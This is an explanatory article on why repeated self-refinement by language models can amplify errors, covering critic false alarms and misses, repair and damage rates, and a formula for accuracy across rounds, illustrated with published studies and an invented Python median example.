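# Error amplification in repeated self-refinement by language models

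## How a self-refinement loop works and where it can go wrong

A language model generates text in reply to a prompt, using statistical patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. Their text is usually fluent, but fluency is a poor guide to truth, and researchers call the plausible falsehoods in it hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They argue that models hallucinate partly because most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so developers who tune a model to score well end up rewarding guesses.

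One common response to such errors is to have the model check its own work. In self-refinement, a person or program asks the model to answer, criticise its answer, and rewrite it using the criticism, then repeats the criticism and rewriting as often as seems useful. The method needs no new training. Its weakness is that the criticism, like the answer, can be plausible but false. Following false criticism can make a good answer worse, and the next round then starts from the worse answer.

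### The loop

The *draft* is the version of the output that enters a round, whether it is the first answer or an earlier revision. The *critic* is the model call that examines the draft and reports problems, and the *reviser* is the model call that rewrites the draft in response. One pass of criticism followed by revision is a *round*. The loop then runs as follows:

1. The model receives the task, *x*, and writes a first draft, *y*₀.
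2. The critic receives the task and the current draft, *y*ₜ, and writes feedback, *f*ₜ.
3. If the feedback reports nothing to fix, or the loop has reached its maximum number of rounds, the loop stops and returns *y*ₜ.
4. Otherwise the reviser receives the task and the whole history so far (*y*₀, *f*₀, …, *y*ₜ, *f*ₜ) and writes *y*ₜ₊₁, which goes back to step 2.

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) describes essentially this algorithm, with one model filling every role under different instructions. Some loops merge steps 2 and 4 and ask for a better version directly, without written criticism.

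A model call has no memory of earlier calls beyond the text in its prompt. The critic sees only the task, the latest draft and some worked examples of good feedback, so it cannot notice if an earlier draft was better. The reviser sees every earlier draft along with the criticism of it. Madaan and colleagues included this history so that the model could learn from past mistakes and avoid repeating them, but the history also carries forward any false criticism.

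In step 3, the critic both finds problems and decides when the work is finished, so if it overlooks an error, the loop ends with the error in place. A designer can add two further rules. A *gate* decides, before revision, whether a draft should go to the reviser. An *acceptance rule* decides, after revision, whether the new version replaces the old one. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) points out that a gate can save the computation needed to generate a revision, while an acceptance rule requires generating the revision first. The four steps above contain no acceptance rule, so whatever the reviser writes becomes the new draft.

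The other large design choice is where the criticism gets its information. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, used the term *intrinsic self-correction* for revision without information from outside the model, and found that models of the day often made their own reasoning worse this way. The alternative is an *outside check*, meaning evidence that the model did not generate by judging its own text, such as a test run, a compiler message, a retrieved document or a proof checker's verdict. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, treat the correct answer itself as a separate source and class it as unrealistic. Researchers can use an answer key in an experiment, but someone who already has the answer has little reason to ask the model. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement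 in AI*, collected 1,250 papers on self-improvement and found that almost every new refinement system among them ties its criticism to some outside signal.

### Self-Refine and its original results

Self-Refine is the usual reference point for the prompting pattern. It had forerunners: Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, trace it to Constitutional AI, an earlier method in which a model evaluated outputs against written principles. What Madaan and colleagues contributed was a general recipe, tested on seven tasks with three models (GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4) and up to four rounds. They reported an average improvement of about 20 percentage points. These are historical results, on models that are now several generations old. The GPT-4 figures were:

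| Task | What the score counts | First draft | After refinement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | comparisons won | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Replying in a dialogue | comparisons won | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Inventing an acronym | comparisons won | 30.4 | 56.0 |
| Making code readable | well-named variables | 27.4 | 56.2 |
| Making code faster | programs sped up | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| Writing a text that uses 20–30 given words | words covered | 15.0 | 45.0 |
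| School mathematics | problems solved | 92.9 | 93.1 |

The average needs careful interpretation because it mixes different kinds of scores. In the first three rows, a judge compared the first draft and the refined version side by side and picked the better one. The two dialogue scores add up to 100 because each is the share of comparisons that version won, so the "gain" of 49.2 points is a winning margin, not a rise in measured quality. On the three tasks scored with automatic measures from earlier work (faster code, word coverage and mathematics), the mean gain across all three models is about 9 points.

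Most of that 9 comes from word coverage. The prompt for the first draft did not clearly state that the text must include every word on the list, whereas the critic's prompt asked which words were missing. Huang and colleagues added the requirement to the first prompt and reran the task on a version of GPT-3.5. Coverage in the first draft was 81.8%, well above the 67.0% that Madaan and colleagues had reported for ChatGPT after refinement. Refining these better drafts lowered coverage to 75.1%. So at least some of the original improvement came from telling the model what the task was.

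Feedback did matter in the other tasks. On sentiment reversal with ChatGPT, specific feedback gave a score of 43.2, generic feedback gave 31.2, and asking for revisions with no feedback gave 0. Progress was not always steady. In one acronym example, the critic's total scores for four successive versions were 11, 17, 12 and 17 out of 25, because a change that helped one quality hurt another. For this task, Self-Refine returned the version with the highest score instead of the last one. This protects against a bad final round only to the extent that the scores are accurate, and the model that wrote the text also assigns them. A model's *self-bias* is the amount by which it rates its own output above the output's true quality.

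Mathematics was the clear exception to these good results. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, self-refinement didn't improve GPT-3.5's score and raised ChatGPT's and GPT-4's by 0.2 points each. Madaan and colleagues attributed this to the critic's inability to tell whether a draft contained an error. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of the problems, though its first drafts were wrong on about 25%. Even if it had objected only to wrong drafts, it would still have passed about three quarters of them.

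When the experimenters used the answer key to send only wrong drafts to the reviser, the gains grew to 4.8 points for GPT-3.5, 1.4 for ChatGPT and 0.7 for GPT-4. An appendix to the paper shows mathematics accuracy rising from 71.3% to 76.2% over four rounds. That loop also used the answer key, so the rise is not evidence that the model could find its own mistakes.

Madaan and colleagues also examined 35 failed refinements from mathematics and code optimisation. In 33% of them the feedback put the error in the wrong place, and in 61% it proposed an unsuitable fix. In the other 6% the feedback was good but the reviser carried it out badly. The sample is small, but on these two tasks almost all the failures came from faulty feedback.

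Later work with stronger models also suggests that models can revise well enough once they are told what is missing. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 hard problems, each with a checklist of what a good answer must contain, and allowed five turns. When the models had to find their own faults, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points and DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1. When told which checklist items their answers had failed, most of the large models scored above 90 by the fifth turn. Newer models have since replaced the ones in this test as well.

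### Two kinds of critic error, four outcomes

A critic can report a problem that the draft does not have (a *false alarm*) or fail to report a real one (a *miss*). It can do both in the same piece of feedback, by objecting to a sound step and overlooking a faulty one.

Huang and colleagues give an example of a false alarm from GPT-3.5. In the problem, Terry eats two yogurts a day, four yogurts cost $5, and the task is to find how much he spends in 30 days. The model's first answer was $75, which is correct. When prompted to find problems with that answer, the model incorrectly identified a mistake, multiplied the daily cost of $2.50 by 15 instead of 30, and changed the answer to $37.50.

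False alarms and misses are properties of the criticism. Whether they do harm depends on the reviser, which may ignore a false alarm or happen to fix a problem that the critic missed. To measure the effect of a whole round, researchers mark each draft right or wrong before the round and mark its revision by the same rule afterwards. Four outcomes are possible: right stays right, right becomes wrong, wrong becomes right, and wrong stays wrong. Two rates summarise them:

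- *Repair rate* = (wrong becomes right) ÷ (all drafts that were wrong before the round)
- *Damage rate* = (right becomes wrong) ÷ (all drafts that were right before the round)

Papers use different names for these two rates. Zhang calls them the recovery rate and the harm rate. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, calls them correction and corruption, and notes that the terms error correction rate (ECR) and error introduction rate (EIR) refer to the same quantities. He also stresses that the rates describe a particular model doing a particular revision on a particular set of tasks, and are not constants of the model.

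Published results often give only the accuracy before and after revision, which hides most of this. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports all four outcomes for five fairly recent models that revised their answers once without outside help. Three of its results appear below as percentages of all items, with the two rates calculated from them. The tasks are SAT (finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula), the multiple-choice part of the reasoning test BBEH, and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems.

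| Model and task | Right stays right | Right becomes wrong | Wrong becomes right | Wrong stays wrong | Damage rate | Repair rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, SAT | 60.3 | 0.4 | 22.6 | 16.7 | 0.7% | 58% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH | 21.75 | 13.25 | 12.75 | 52.25 | 38% | 20% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Humanity's Last Exam | 2.5 | 8.5 | 11.0 | 78.0 | 77% | 12% |

Self-refinement worked best in the first row. A proposed solution to a logical formula is easy to check, and the model corrected more than half of its wrong answers while spoiling almost none of the right ones. In the second row, a quarter of all the answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. These changes nearly cancelled out, moving accuracy from 35% to 34.5%, so comparing accuracy before and after the round would miss them. In the third row, the model abandoned 77% of its right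 answers, yet accuracy rose slightly, by an amount that was not statistically significant. Only 11% of its answers were right to begin with, and many of those were probably lucky guesses that the model lost when it guessed again.

Revision improved the average score across the five models on every benchmark that Stav and colleagues tried, so a loop without outside help does not necessarily make things worse.

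### An invented example

Suppose a programmer asks for a Python function that returns the median of a list with an even number of entries. The median is then the average of the two middle values once the list is in order. (This example is made up to show the mechanism.) The first draft is:

```
s = sorted(values)
n = len(s)
return (s[n//2 - 1] + s[n//2]) / 2
```

The draft is right because Python counts positions from zero. For the list [1, 3, 5, 7], *n* is 4, so the function reads positions 1 and 2, which hold 3 and 5, and returns 4.

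In round one the critic objects that the function uses the wrong positions, since the median of an even-length list is the average of the values at positions *n*/2 and *n*/2 + 1. That formula is a real one, and it is correct for lists whose positions start from one. Counted that way, positions 2 and 3 hold 3 and 5, the very values that the draft already uses. The objection is a false alarm. The reviser follows it and changes the last line:

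```
return (s[n//2] + s[n//2 + 1]) / 2
```

The function now reads positions 2 and 3 counted from zero, which hold 5 and 7, and returns 6. (On a list of two entries it crashes, because there is no position 2.)

In round two, the critic receives the task and the new version of the code. It approves the code because it matches the textbook formula, missing the error that round one introduced into a correct draft. The critic's approval is also the stopping rule, so the loop ends and the programmer gets a function that returns 6.

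The reviser correctly made the change the feedback asked for. The false alarm and the miss both come from applying a formula that counts from one to a language that counts from zero, so the second check was not independent of the first. Running either version on [1, 3, 5, 7] and comparing the result with a median worked out by hand would have shown whether that version was correct.

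## When another round raises accuracy and when it lowers it

The repair rate and the damage rate are percentages of different groups of drafts, so comparing them directly can mislead. Suppose a round repairs 30% of wrong drafts and damages 5% of right ones. If 90 of 100 drafts start out right, the round repairs three and damages four or five, so accuracy falls.

### The arithmetic of one round

Let *p* be the accuracy before the round (the share of drafts that are right), *c* the repair rate and γ (gamma) the damage rate. Out of *N* drafts, *pN* are right, and the round damages a share γ of them, so it loses *pN*γ right answers. The other (1 − *p*)*N* drafts are wrong, and the round repairs a share *c* of them, so it gains (1 − *p*)*Nc*. Subtracting the losses from the gains and dividing by *N* gives:

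change in accuracy = (1 − *p*)*c* − *p*γ

This is bookkeeping, not a theory of how models behave. Reitich points out that it holds exactly for any set of drafts.

A round breaks even when the gains equal the losses, (1 − *p*)*c* = *p*γ, which rearranges to:

*c*/γ = *p*/(1 − *p*)

If *c*/γ is larger than the right-hand side, the round raises accuracy. If it is smaller, the round lowers it. The requirement tightens quickly as drafts get better:

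| Accuracy before the round | Repair rate needed, as a multiple of the damage rate | Highest damage rate that perfect repair could offset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.75 | 3 | 33% |
| 0.90 | 9 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 5.3% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 1.0% |

The last column follows because a repair rate cannot exceed 100%. At 95% accuracy, a round that damages more than 1 in 19 right drafts lowers accuracy even if it repairs every wrong one. A loop that helped an older model can therefore hurt a newer one, even if its repair and damage rates stay the same, because the newer model gets more first drafts right. Liu and Meng use the same condition as a stopping rule in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, and Zhang applies the same arithmetic to 29 openly available models.

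The repair rate may also drop as models improve. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, gave three models 500 of the harder problems from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and asked them to check and correct the solutions they had got wrong. DeepSeek-Chat solved 94% of the problems at the first attempt and repaired 5 of its 30 errors (17%). GPT-3.5 solved 66% and repaired 27% of its errors, and Claude 3 Haiku solved 70% and repaired 29%. Li's explanation is that a strong model's few remaining errors are deeper ones, such as misreading the problem, while a weak model makes more arithmetic slips that it can catch on a second look. This is plausible, but 30 errors are too few to establish it. The 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek's repair rate runs from 6% to 35%, which includes the other two models' rates.

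### One procedure, opposite results

In Reitich's clearest illustration, two small models, Llama 3.2 and Mistral, each solved 500 arithmetic problems alone, then solved them again with the other model's worked solution in the prompt.

| Model answering | Solution supplied by | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the solution | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers damaged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
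| Llama 3.2 | Mistral | 0.838 | 0.674 | 32 of 81 (40%) | 114 of 419 (27%) |
| Mistral | Llama 3.2 | 0.346 | 0.852 | 263 of 327 (80%) | 10 of 173 (6%) |

This experiment had no critic, but a poor worked solution can mislead a model in the same way as false criticism in a refinement loop. In both cases, the model sees plausible but wrong text when it could have answered correctly without it.

In the first row, accuracy fell by 16 points even though the repair rate was higher than the damage rate, because there were five times as many right answers to damage as wrong ones to repair. With those two rates, accuracy would stay the same if it started at about 0.59. For a model that starts at 0.346, as Mistral did, they would have raised accuracy by 16 points. The actual gain in the second row was much larger because both rates were also better, as Llama's solutions were right far more often than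 Mistral's.

### What accuracy totals hide

The best-known evidence that self-correction can lower accuracy comes from Huang and colleagues, who in 2023 asked four models to answer a question, look for problems in the answer, and answer again, for up to two rounds. Recent models have done better in similar tests. The table gives the percentage of right answers on GSM8K and on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

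| Model | GSM8K, first answer | Round 1 | Round 2 | CommonsenseQA, first answer | Round 1 | Round 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 | 84.0 | 81.5 | 83.0 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 |

Every model was less accurate after self-correction than on its first answers, on both tests. GPT-3.5 answered the full question sets, but the other three answered random samples of 200, so their smaller changes reflect only a few questions. GPT-3.5's drop on CommonsenseQA is far too large to be chance. Huang and colleagues attribute it to the wrong options, which often look relevant, so that a prompt to find problems pushes the model towards one of them.

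The wording of the feedback prompt also affected accuracy. With three different prompts, Llama-2's accuracy on GSM8K after one round was 43.5%, 46.5% and 58.0%. On CommonsenseQA, the same three prompts gave 37.5%, 26.0% and 24.0%, so the best prompt for mathematics was the worst for everyday knowledge.

Huang and colleagues found that earlier papers reporting gains from self-correction on these tests had used the answer key to stop the loop once an answer was right. When they used the answer key the same way, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K and from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonsenseQA. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 95.5% to 97.5% on GSM8K and from 82.0% to 85.5% on CommonsenseQA. Stopping at every right answer sets γ to zero, which removes the loss term from the identity, so accuracy cannot fall. Even a reviser that guessed at random would raise accuracy whenever it guessed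 right.

Telling some newer models which of their answers are wrong also raises their accuracy. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) tested this with five models, telling them only whether each first answer was correct. Compared with ordinary self-reflection, this raised accuracy by between 1.1 points (DeepSeek-R1) and 7.4 points (GPT-4o).

In Huang and colleagues' first round on GSM8K without the answer key, GPT-4 went from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183, so the round damaged eight more answers than it repaired. Since only nine answers were wrong at the start, Reitich calculated that the round repaired between 0 and 9 answers and damaged between 8 and 17. The damage rate therefore lies between 4% and 9%, but the repair rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. The critic could have produced this total by finding no real errors, or by finding all nine and raising more false alarms.

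The run with the answer key is easier to reconstruct because the loop never revised a right answer. GPT-4 went from 191 right answers to 195, so it must have repaired exactly four of the nine wrong ones. But with only nine wrong answers, one more repair would raise the repair rate by 11 percentage points. The repair rate is hard to measure whenever accuracy is high, because there are few errors to count.

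### How the critic's mistakes set the two rates

Suppose the critic either passes or flags each draft, and the loop leaves passed drafts alone. A right draft can then become wrong only if the critic raises a false alarm and the reviser ruins the draft in response. A wrong draft can become right only if the critic flags it and the reviser fixes it. Multiplying the chances of the two steps gives:

γ = (false-alarm rate) × (chance that a false alarm ruins the draft)

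*c* = (1 − miss rate) × (chance that the reviser fixes a flagged error)

Here the false-alarm rate is the share of correct drafts that the critic flags, and the miss rate is the share of wrong drafts that it passes. A wrong draft flagged for the wrong reason still counts as flagged, and the effect of the bad advice is counted as a lower chance that the revision fixes the draft.

A hypothetical critic flags 20% of right drafts and 60% of wrong ones. The reviser then makes a quarter of the flagged right drafts wrong and fixes half of the flagged wrong ones. This gives γ = 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 and *c* = 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, the rates in the example that opened this section.

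With 1,000 drafts, 900 of them right, the critic wrongly flags 180 right drafts, and the reviser ruins 45 of those. The critic also flags 60 of the 100 wrong drafts, and the reviser fixes 30. Accuracy falls from 0.900 to 0.885. The next round starts with fewer right drafts to damage and more wrong ones to repair, so the loss is smaller, and accuracy drops to about 0.875.

With the same numbers, reducing the critic's false alarms helps more at 90% accuracy, and reducing its misses helps more at 60%. At 90%, halving the false-alarm rate to 10% would turn the first round's loss of 1.5 points into a gain of 0.75. Eliminating every miss but no false alarms would produce a gain of only 0.5. At 60%, catching every miss would add 8 points to the round's gain, and halving the false alarms would add 1.5.

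The two formulas do not apply to a loop that rewrites every draft regardless of the critic's verdict. Under the formula for *c*, the repair rate cannot exceed the share of wrong drafts that the critic flags. In Li's experiment, Claude 3 Haiku labelled only 10% of its wrong solutions as wrong when asked for a verdict, but repaired 29% when asked to check and correct them. The second prompt went to every wrong solution, so the model could reach the right answer by solving the problem again without identifying the error. Researchers have to measure *c* and γ directly for such loops.

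### Many rounds

If the two rates stay the same from round to round, one round's arithmetic determines all the later ones. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, worked out the result. Let *p*ₜ be the accuracy after *t* rounds. The right answers after the next round are the right drafts that survive plus the wrong drafts that the round repairs:

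*p*ₜ₊₁ = *p*ₜ(1 − γ) + (1 − *p*ₜ)*c* = *c* + (1 − *c* − γ)*p*ₜ

At one particular accuracy, *L*, a round leaves the total unchanged. Putting *L* on both sides gives *L* = *c* + (1 − *c* − γ)*L*, and so:

*L* = *c*/(*c* + γ)

Subtracting *L* from both sides of the equation for *p*ₜ₊₁ then gives *p*ₜ₊₁ − *L* = (1 − *c* − γ)(*p*ₜ − *L*). Each round multiplies the distance from *L* by the same factor, so after *t* rounds:

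*p*ₜ = *L* + (1 − *c* − γ)ᵗ(*p*₀ − *L*)

For the invented critic, *L* = 0.30/0.35, or about 0.857, and each round leaves 65% of the remaining distance.

| Rounds | Starting at 0.90 | Starting at 0.60 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.885 | 0.690 |
| 2 | 0.875 | 0.749 |
| 3 | 0.869 | 0.787 |
| 5 | 0.862 | 0.827 |
| No limit | 0.857 | 0.857 |

*L* is also the break-even accuracy from the one-round condition, so another round raises accuracy that is below *L* and lowers accuracy that is above it. The starting accuracy doesn't affect the accuracy the loop eventually reaches, so the advantage of a good first draft disappears in a long loop.

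The formula also implies that accuracy moves steadily towards *L*, without crossing it, as long as a right draft is more likely than a wrong one to lead to a right answer (1 − γ greater than *c*). So if the first round lowers accuracy, later rounds will not recover the loss. If accuracy rises for two rounds and then falls, the rates cannot be constant, unless the change is due to chance.

Answers can keep changing after the accuracy curve flattens. When the invented loop reaches an accuracy of 0.857, each round still turns about 4.3% of all drafts from correct to wrong and another 4.3% from wrong to correct. Stopping at round ten or round eleven therefore gives the same accuracy but different sets of wrong answers.

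### How well the formula predicts real loops

Yang and colleagues tested the formula with eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo, Qwen-Max and Llama3-8B, and eight datasets covering mathematics, code, instruction following and several kinds of question answering. In each new round, they repeated the question and included only the latest answer. They estimated the starting accuracy and the two rates from a single round, used them to predict a curve, and compared it with five actual rounds. They ran only some of the 64 combinations of model and dataset because running them all would have cost too much. They judged the match by plotting the two curves together, and the curves were close.

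Further experiments tested some of the formula's less obvious consequences. Llama3-8B's accuracy converged to the same value whether 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the first answers it was given were right. Changing the prompt to "Are you sure?" made the same model's accuracy on GSM8K fall towards a lower limit, as the formula predicts when *L* is below the starting accuracy. Using the answer key to keep right answers from being changed raised accuracy past the limit of the ordinary loop.

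The limit *L* depends on the model, the task and the prompt. If Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite kept the same rates in every round as it had on Stav and colleagues' logical formulas (58% repair, 0.7% damage), its limit would be about 99%. Yang and colleagues were therefore too broad in writing that their theory "almost announces the death of intrinsic self-correction". They drew that conclusion because accuracy cannot pass *L* and the limits they measured were not very high.

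In *MarkovScale*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) derived the same limit and compared it with the accuracy a small reasoning model reached on five mathematics benchmarks. The two differed by 2.88 percentage points on average, but by 0.1 points or less on three of the benchmarks, so the difference on the other two must have averaged about 7 points. Some of that could be chance, because two of the five benchmarks have only 30 problems each, and a single answer on those changes accuracy by 3.3 points.

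These results support the formula for loops that ask again and carry over only the last answer. The formula assumes that the rates stay constant, that they are the same for every question, and that only a draft's correctness affects the next round. Loops with written criticism and a long history depart further from these assumptions.

### Do the rates stay constant?

Yang and colleagues measured both rates over successive rounds for Llama3-8B and found them nearly constant. The rates changed in other experiments. In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025), models that wrote free-form answers made many helpful changes in the early rounds but increasingly replaced right answers with wrong ones in later rounds. When the models chose from fixed options instead, accuracy rose slowly.

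*Reflection or Re-Generation?* followed models through up to five passes and found almost no further gain after the first revision. Under the formula, each gain is 1 − *c* − γ times the previous one, so the gains would stop this abruptly only if the rates changed or *c* + γ was close to 1. If *c* + γ was close to 1, a revised answer is about equally likely to be right whether the draft was right or wrong, much as if the model had ignored the draft and answered afresh.

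In Huang and colleagues' GSM8K results, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% to 89.0%. Constant rates of about *c* = 0.32 and γ = 0.06, close to the invented critic's, would produce this decline. That is weak evidence for constant rates, because two adjustable rates can easily match two changes. No constant rates can produce GPT-4-Turbo's sequence of 91.5%, 88.0% and 90.0%, because the repair rate would have to be above 100%. But the recovery in the second round was only four answers out of 200.

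Small test sets are also a problem in *Refining Over Resampling*, where Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) refined several solutions to each problem in parallel and took a vote among the results. With eight solutions per problem, Ministral-8B scored 45.0%, 35.0%, 42.5% and 40.0% on a set of competition problems after two, three, four and five rounds. Each problem is worth 2.5 percentage points, so chance could account for much of the variation, and the formula does not cover the vote. Bilal and colleagues used a vote because they found that corrections to single solutions were noisy.

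### Unequal questions

The overall rates can change between rounds even if the rates for each question stay constant. Suppose that half of the wrong drafts have a 60% chance of repair in each round and the other half have no chance. The repair rate in the first round is 30%. After that round, 40% of the fixable drafts are still wrong, along with all of the unfixable ones. The fixable drafts now make up two sevenths of the wrong drafts, so the repair rate in the second round is about 17%. (This ignores newly damaged drafts, which may be easier to repair.) A forecast that assumed the first round's repair rate would continue would overestimate later repairs.

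Li's results allow a rough check. If repaired answers stayed repaired, a constant repair rate *c* would fix 1 − (1 − *c*)³ of the errors within three rounds.

| Model | Repaired in a single attempt | Forecast for three rounds | Repaired within three rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 27% | 61% | 68% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 29% | 64% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 17% | 42% | 20% |

The forecast is fairly close for the two weaker models but about double the actual result for DeepSeek, the strongest, which stopped improving after the first round. This would make sense if DeepSeek could not fix most of its remaining errors. The comparison is rough because the three-round procedure used a separate verification step, and DeepSeek's figures again come from only 30 errors.

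Measuring the rates separately for each question would avoid the averaging. Wang and colleagues tried to predict these rates but found the estimates too unstable to use, so they went back to one pair of rates per dataset.

Averaged rates can also fail when the mix of tasks changes. Reitich generated arithmetic problems at five levels of nesting, estimated the rates on two batches, and used them to predict the final accuracy on a third. The test used Mistral answering with Llama's solutions. With equal numbers of problems at each level, predictions from a single pair of rates were off by 0.8 points on average. When he reweighted the third batch so that all its problems came from one level, the average error rose to 7.1 points. The equal-mix forecast was accurate partly because errors at different levels cancelled out. Estimating separate rates for each level reduced the error to 3.8 points.

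The right groups are harder to find for real tasks. In a related experiment where one model chose between two candidate answers, Reitich tried six surface features of GSM8K problems, such as length and number of sentences. The features separated the problems only weakly.

Rough rates can still be enough when the effect is large. When Llama answered with Mistral's solutions, the rates from two batches predicted a loss of accuracy at every level of nesting in the third batch. Average accuracy was 84.9% without the solutions, compared with 64.9% when Llama always received them.

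### Memory beyond the last draft

The formula gives every wrong draft the same chance of being corrected and every right draft the same chance of staying right. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the model saw only its latest answer, so earlier rounds could not influence it directly. They can in Self-Refine, where the reviser sees the whole history. Even without that history, the text of a draft partly reflects how it was produced. A solution with one arithmetic slip and a solution that misreads the problem are both wrong, but the next round may have very different chances of correcting them.

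Reitich tested this on a chain of two steps. Mistral answered each problem alone, then answered it again with Llama's worked solution. Qwen 2.5 then checked Mistral's second answer and replaced it if it judged the answer wrong. If the second step depends only on whether the middle answer is right, multiplying the rates of the two steps should predict how often a right or wrong first answer leads to a right or wrong final one. Within each batch of 600 problems, these predictions differed from the observed rates by 2 to 6 percentage points on average. The largest difference for any type of problem was 13 points.

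In this chain, whether the middle answer was right was usually enough to predict the outcome fairly well, though not for every type of problem. The experiment had only two steps, and a different model carried out the second. When a model repeatedly criticises its own text with its earlier criticism still in the prompt, earlier rounds can affect the next one in more ways.

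## Critics that report problems that do not exist

If a loop revises only the drafts its critic rejects, the damage rate cannot exceed the false-alarm rate. In *MedPhysBench*, Nusrat (2026) asked twelve recent models to check correct calculations in medical physics, and their false-alarm rates ranged from 0% to 85%. The rate depends on the model, the wording of the prompt, and what information the critic has besides the draft.

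### Prompts that expect a fault

A prompt like "find the problems with this answer" implies that the answer has problems, and a critic can comply only by naming some. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues, 2026) used an extreme version of this prompt to try to get more dependable answers from GPT-5 for industrial work. The model writes a draft, a second call identifies exactly three inaccuracies or missed requirements, and a third call corrects all three.

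They fixed the number to keep the critic from returning a "vacuous non-critique". That is a real risk, since Self-Refine's critic approved most of the wrong answers in mathematics. But with a quota, the number of complaints no longer depends on the number of faults. A critic that must make three complaints will raise at least two false alarms if the draft has one fault, and will leave out at least two faults if the draft has five.

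Freeman and colleagues ran the procedure ten times on one task, planning a software project, and GPT-5 judged the revised plan better than the draft every time. The judge compared the two plans but did not check whether the three flaws the critic listed were real. The researchers warn that a model judging its own output may favor longer, more structured text, and that these flaws may have been only points of style.

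A prompt can also cause false alarms without stating that a fault exists. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked five models whether short Python programs met their written requirements. A short prompt asked for a yes or no, and a longer one also asked for an explanation and a corrected program if the answer was no. On the HumanEval exercises, GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct programs with the short prompt and 73.2% with the longer one. The verdict came first with both prompts, so GPT-4o rejected more programs before it had written any explanation or correction.

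Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the experiment with six newer models, mostly small and cheap ones such as Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. The longer prompt raised rejections of correct programs from 10.6% to 16.0%. In Jin and Chen's results, by Farrag's calculation, the average had gone from 41.9% to 60.7%. Stronger models were less sensitive to the wording: the rise was 1.9 points for Claude Opus 5.5 and 7.8 for Haiku. (Longer criticism can have a similar effect. Researchers working on CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to criticise code, found that longer critiques can contain more invented bugs.)

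A critic's accuracy can also depend on whether it gives its reason before its verdict. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) gave twelve models Verilog hardware designs and asked whether each design met its specification. The standard format put the verdict first. For three models that normally gave short answers, putting the reason first raised accuracy by an average of 8 percentage points. Telling them to trace the logic step by step, but still after the verdict, lowered accuracy by about a point. With both changes, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 70% to 86%, mostly because it rejected fewer correct designs. Reasoning written after a verdict rarely changed it, and in 15 responses the explanation contradicted the verdict above it.

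Asking the same critic again helps much less. Mahmud took five answers per design from three models and used the majority verdict, but 93–94% of the designs got five identical votes and accuracy did not improve. In Farrag's data, there were 167 cases where a model rejected a correct program and then reviewed it again, and in 139 of them it rejected the program a second time. A second opinion from the same model will therefore usually repeat a false alarm.

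### False alarms that turn out to be true

To count false alarms, researchers need work they know is correct, but their labels are sometimes wrong. Farrag found that the published tests for MBPP, one of the three sets of programs Jin and Chen used, defined their checks but never ran them. MBPP's 533 entries also came from only 91 distinct tasks, so one faulty program labeled correct could count against a reviewer several times.

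Farrag dropped the programs that failed stronger tests, which left 424 labelled correct, and searched those for inputs that produced wrong results. The search found defects in 79 programs. Many of the defects appear only in unusual cases, such as numbers too large for the program to store. Farrag's last large batch of checks, on programs that reviewers had rejected, confirmed 39 of the defects, and a reviewer had already named the problem in 29 of those cases. With the labels corrected, the false-alarm rate was 3.7% for the short prompt and 5.9% for the longer one. These figures may be slightly low, because Farrag searched hardest among the rejected programs and may have missed defects in accepted ones.

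*Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) examined mathematical proofs that annotators had marked correct but models had rejected. It reports that when GPT-5 mini or a stronger model rejected such a proof, it had usually found a serious error that the annotators had missed. Many smaller models, however, raised large numbers of unwarranted objections. Published false-alarm rates are therefore likely to be too high, and most misleading for the strongest models.

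Some objections are neither clearly true nor clearly false. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) has a separate category for "defensible" alarms, where a step in a solution is correct but so thinly justified that a strict reader could object. A reviser does no harm by adding the missing justification.

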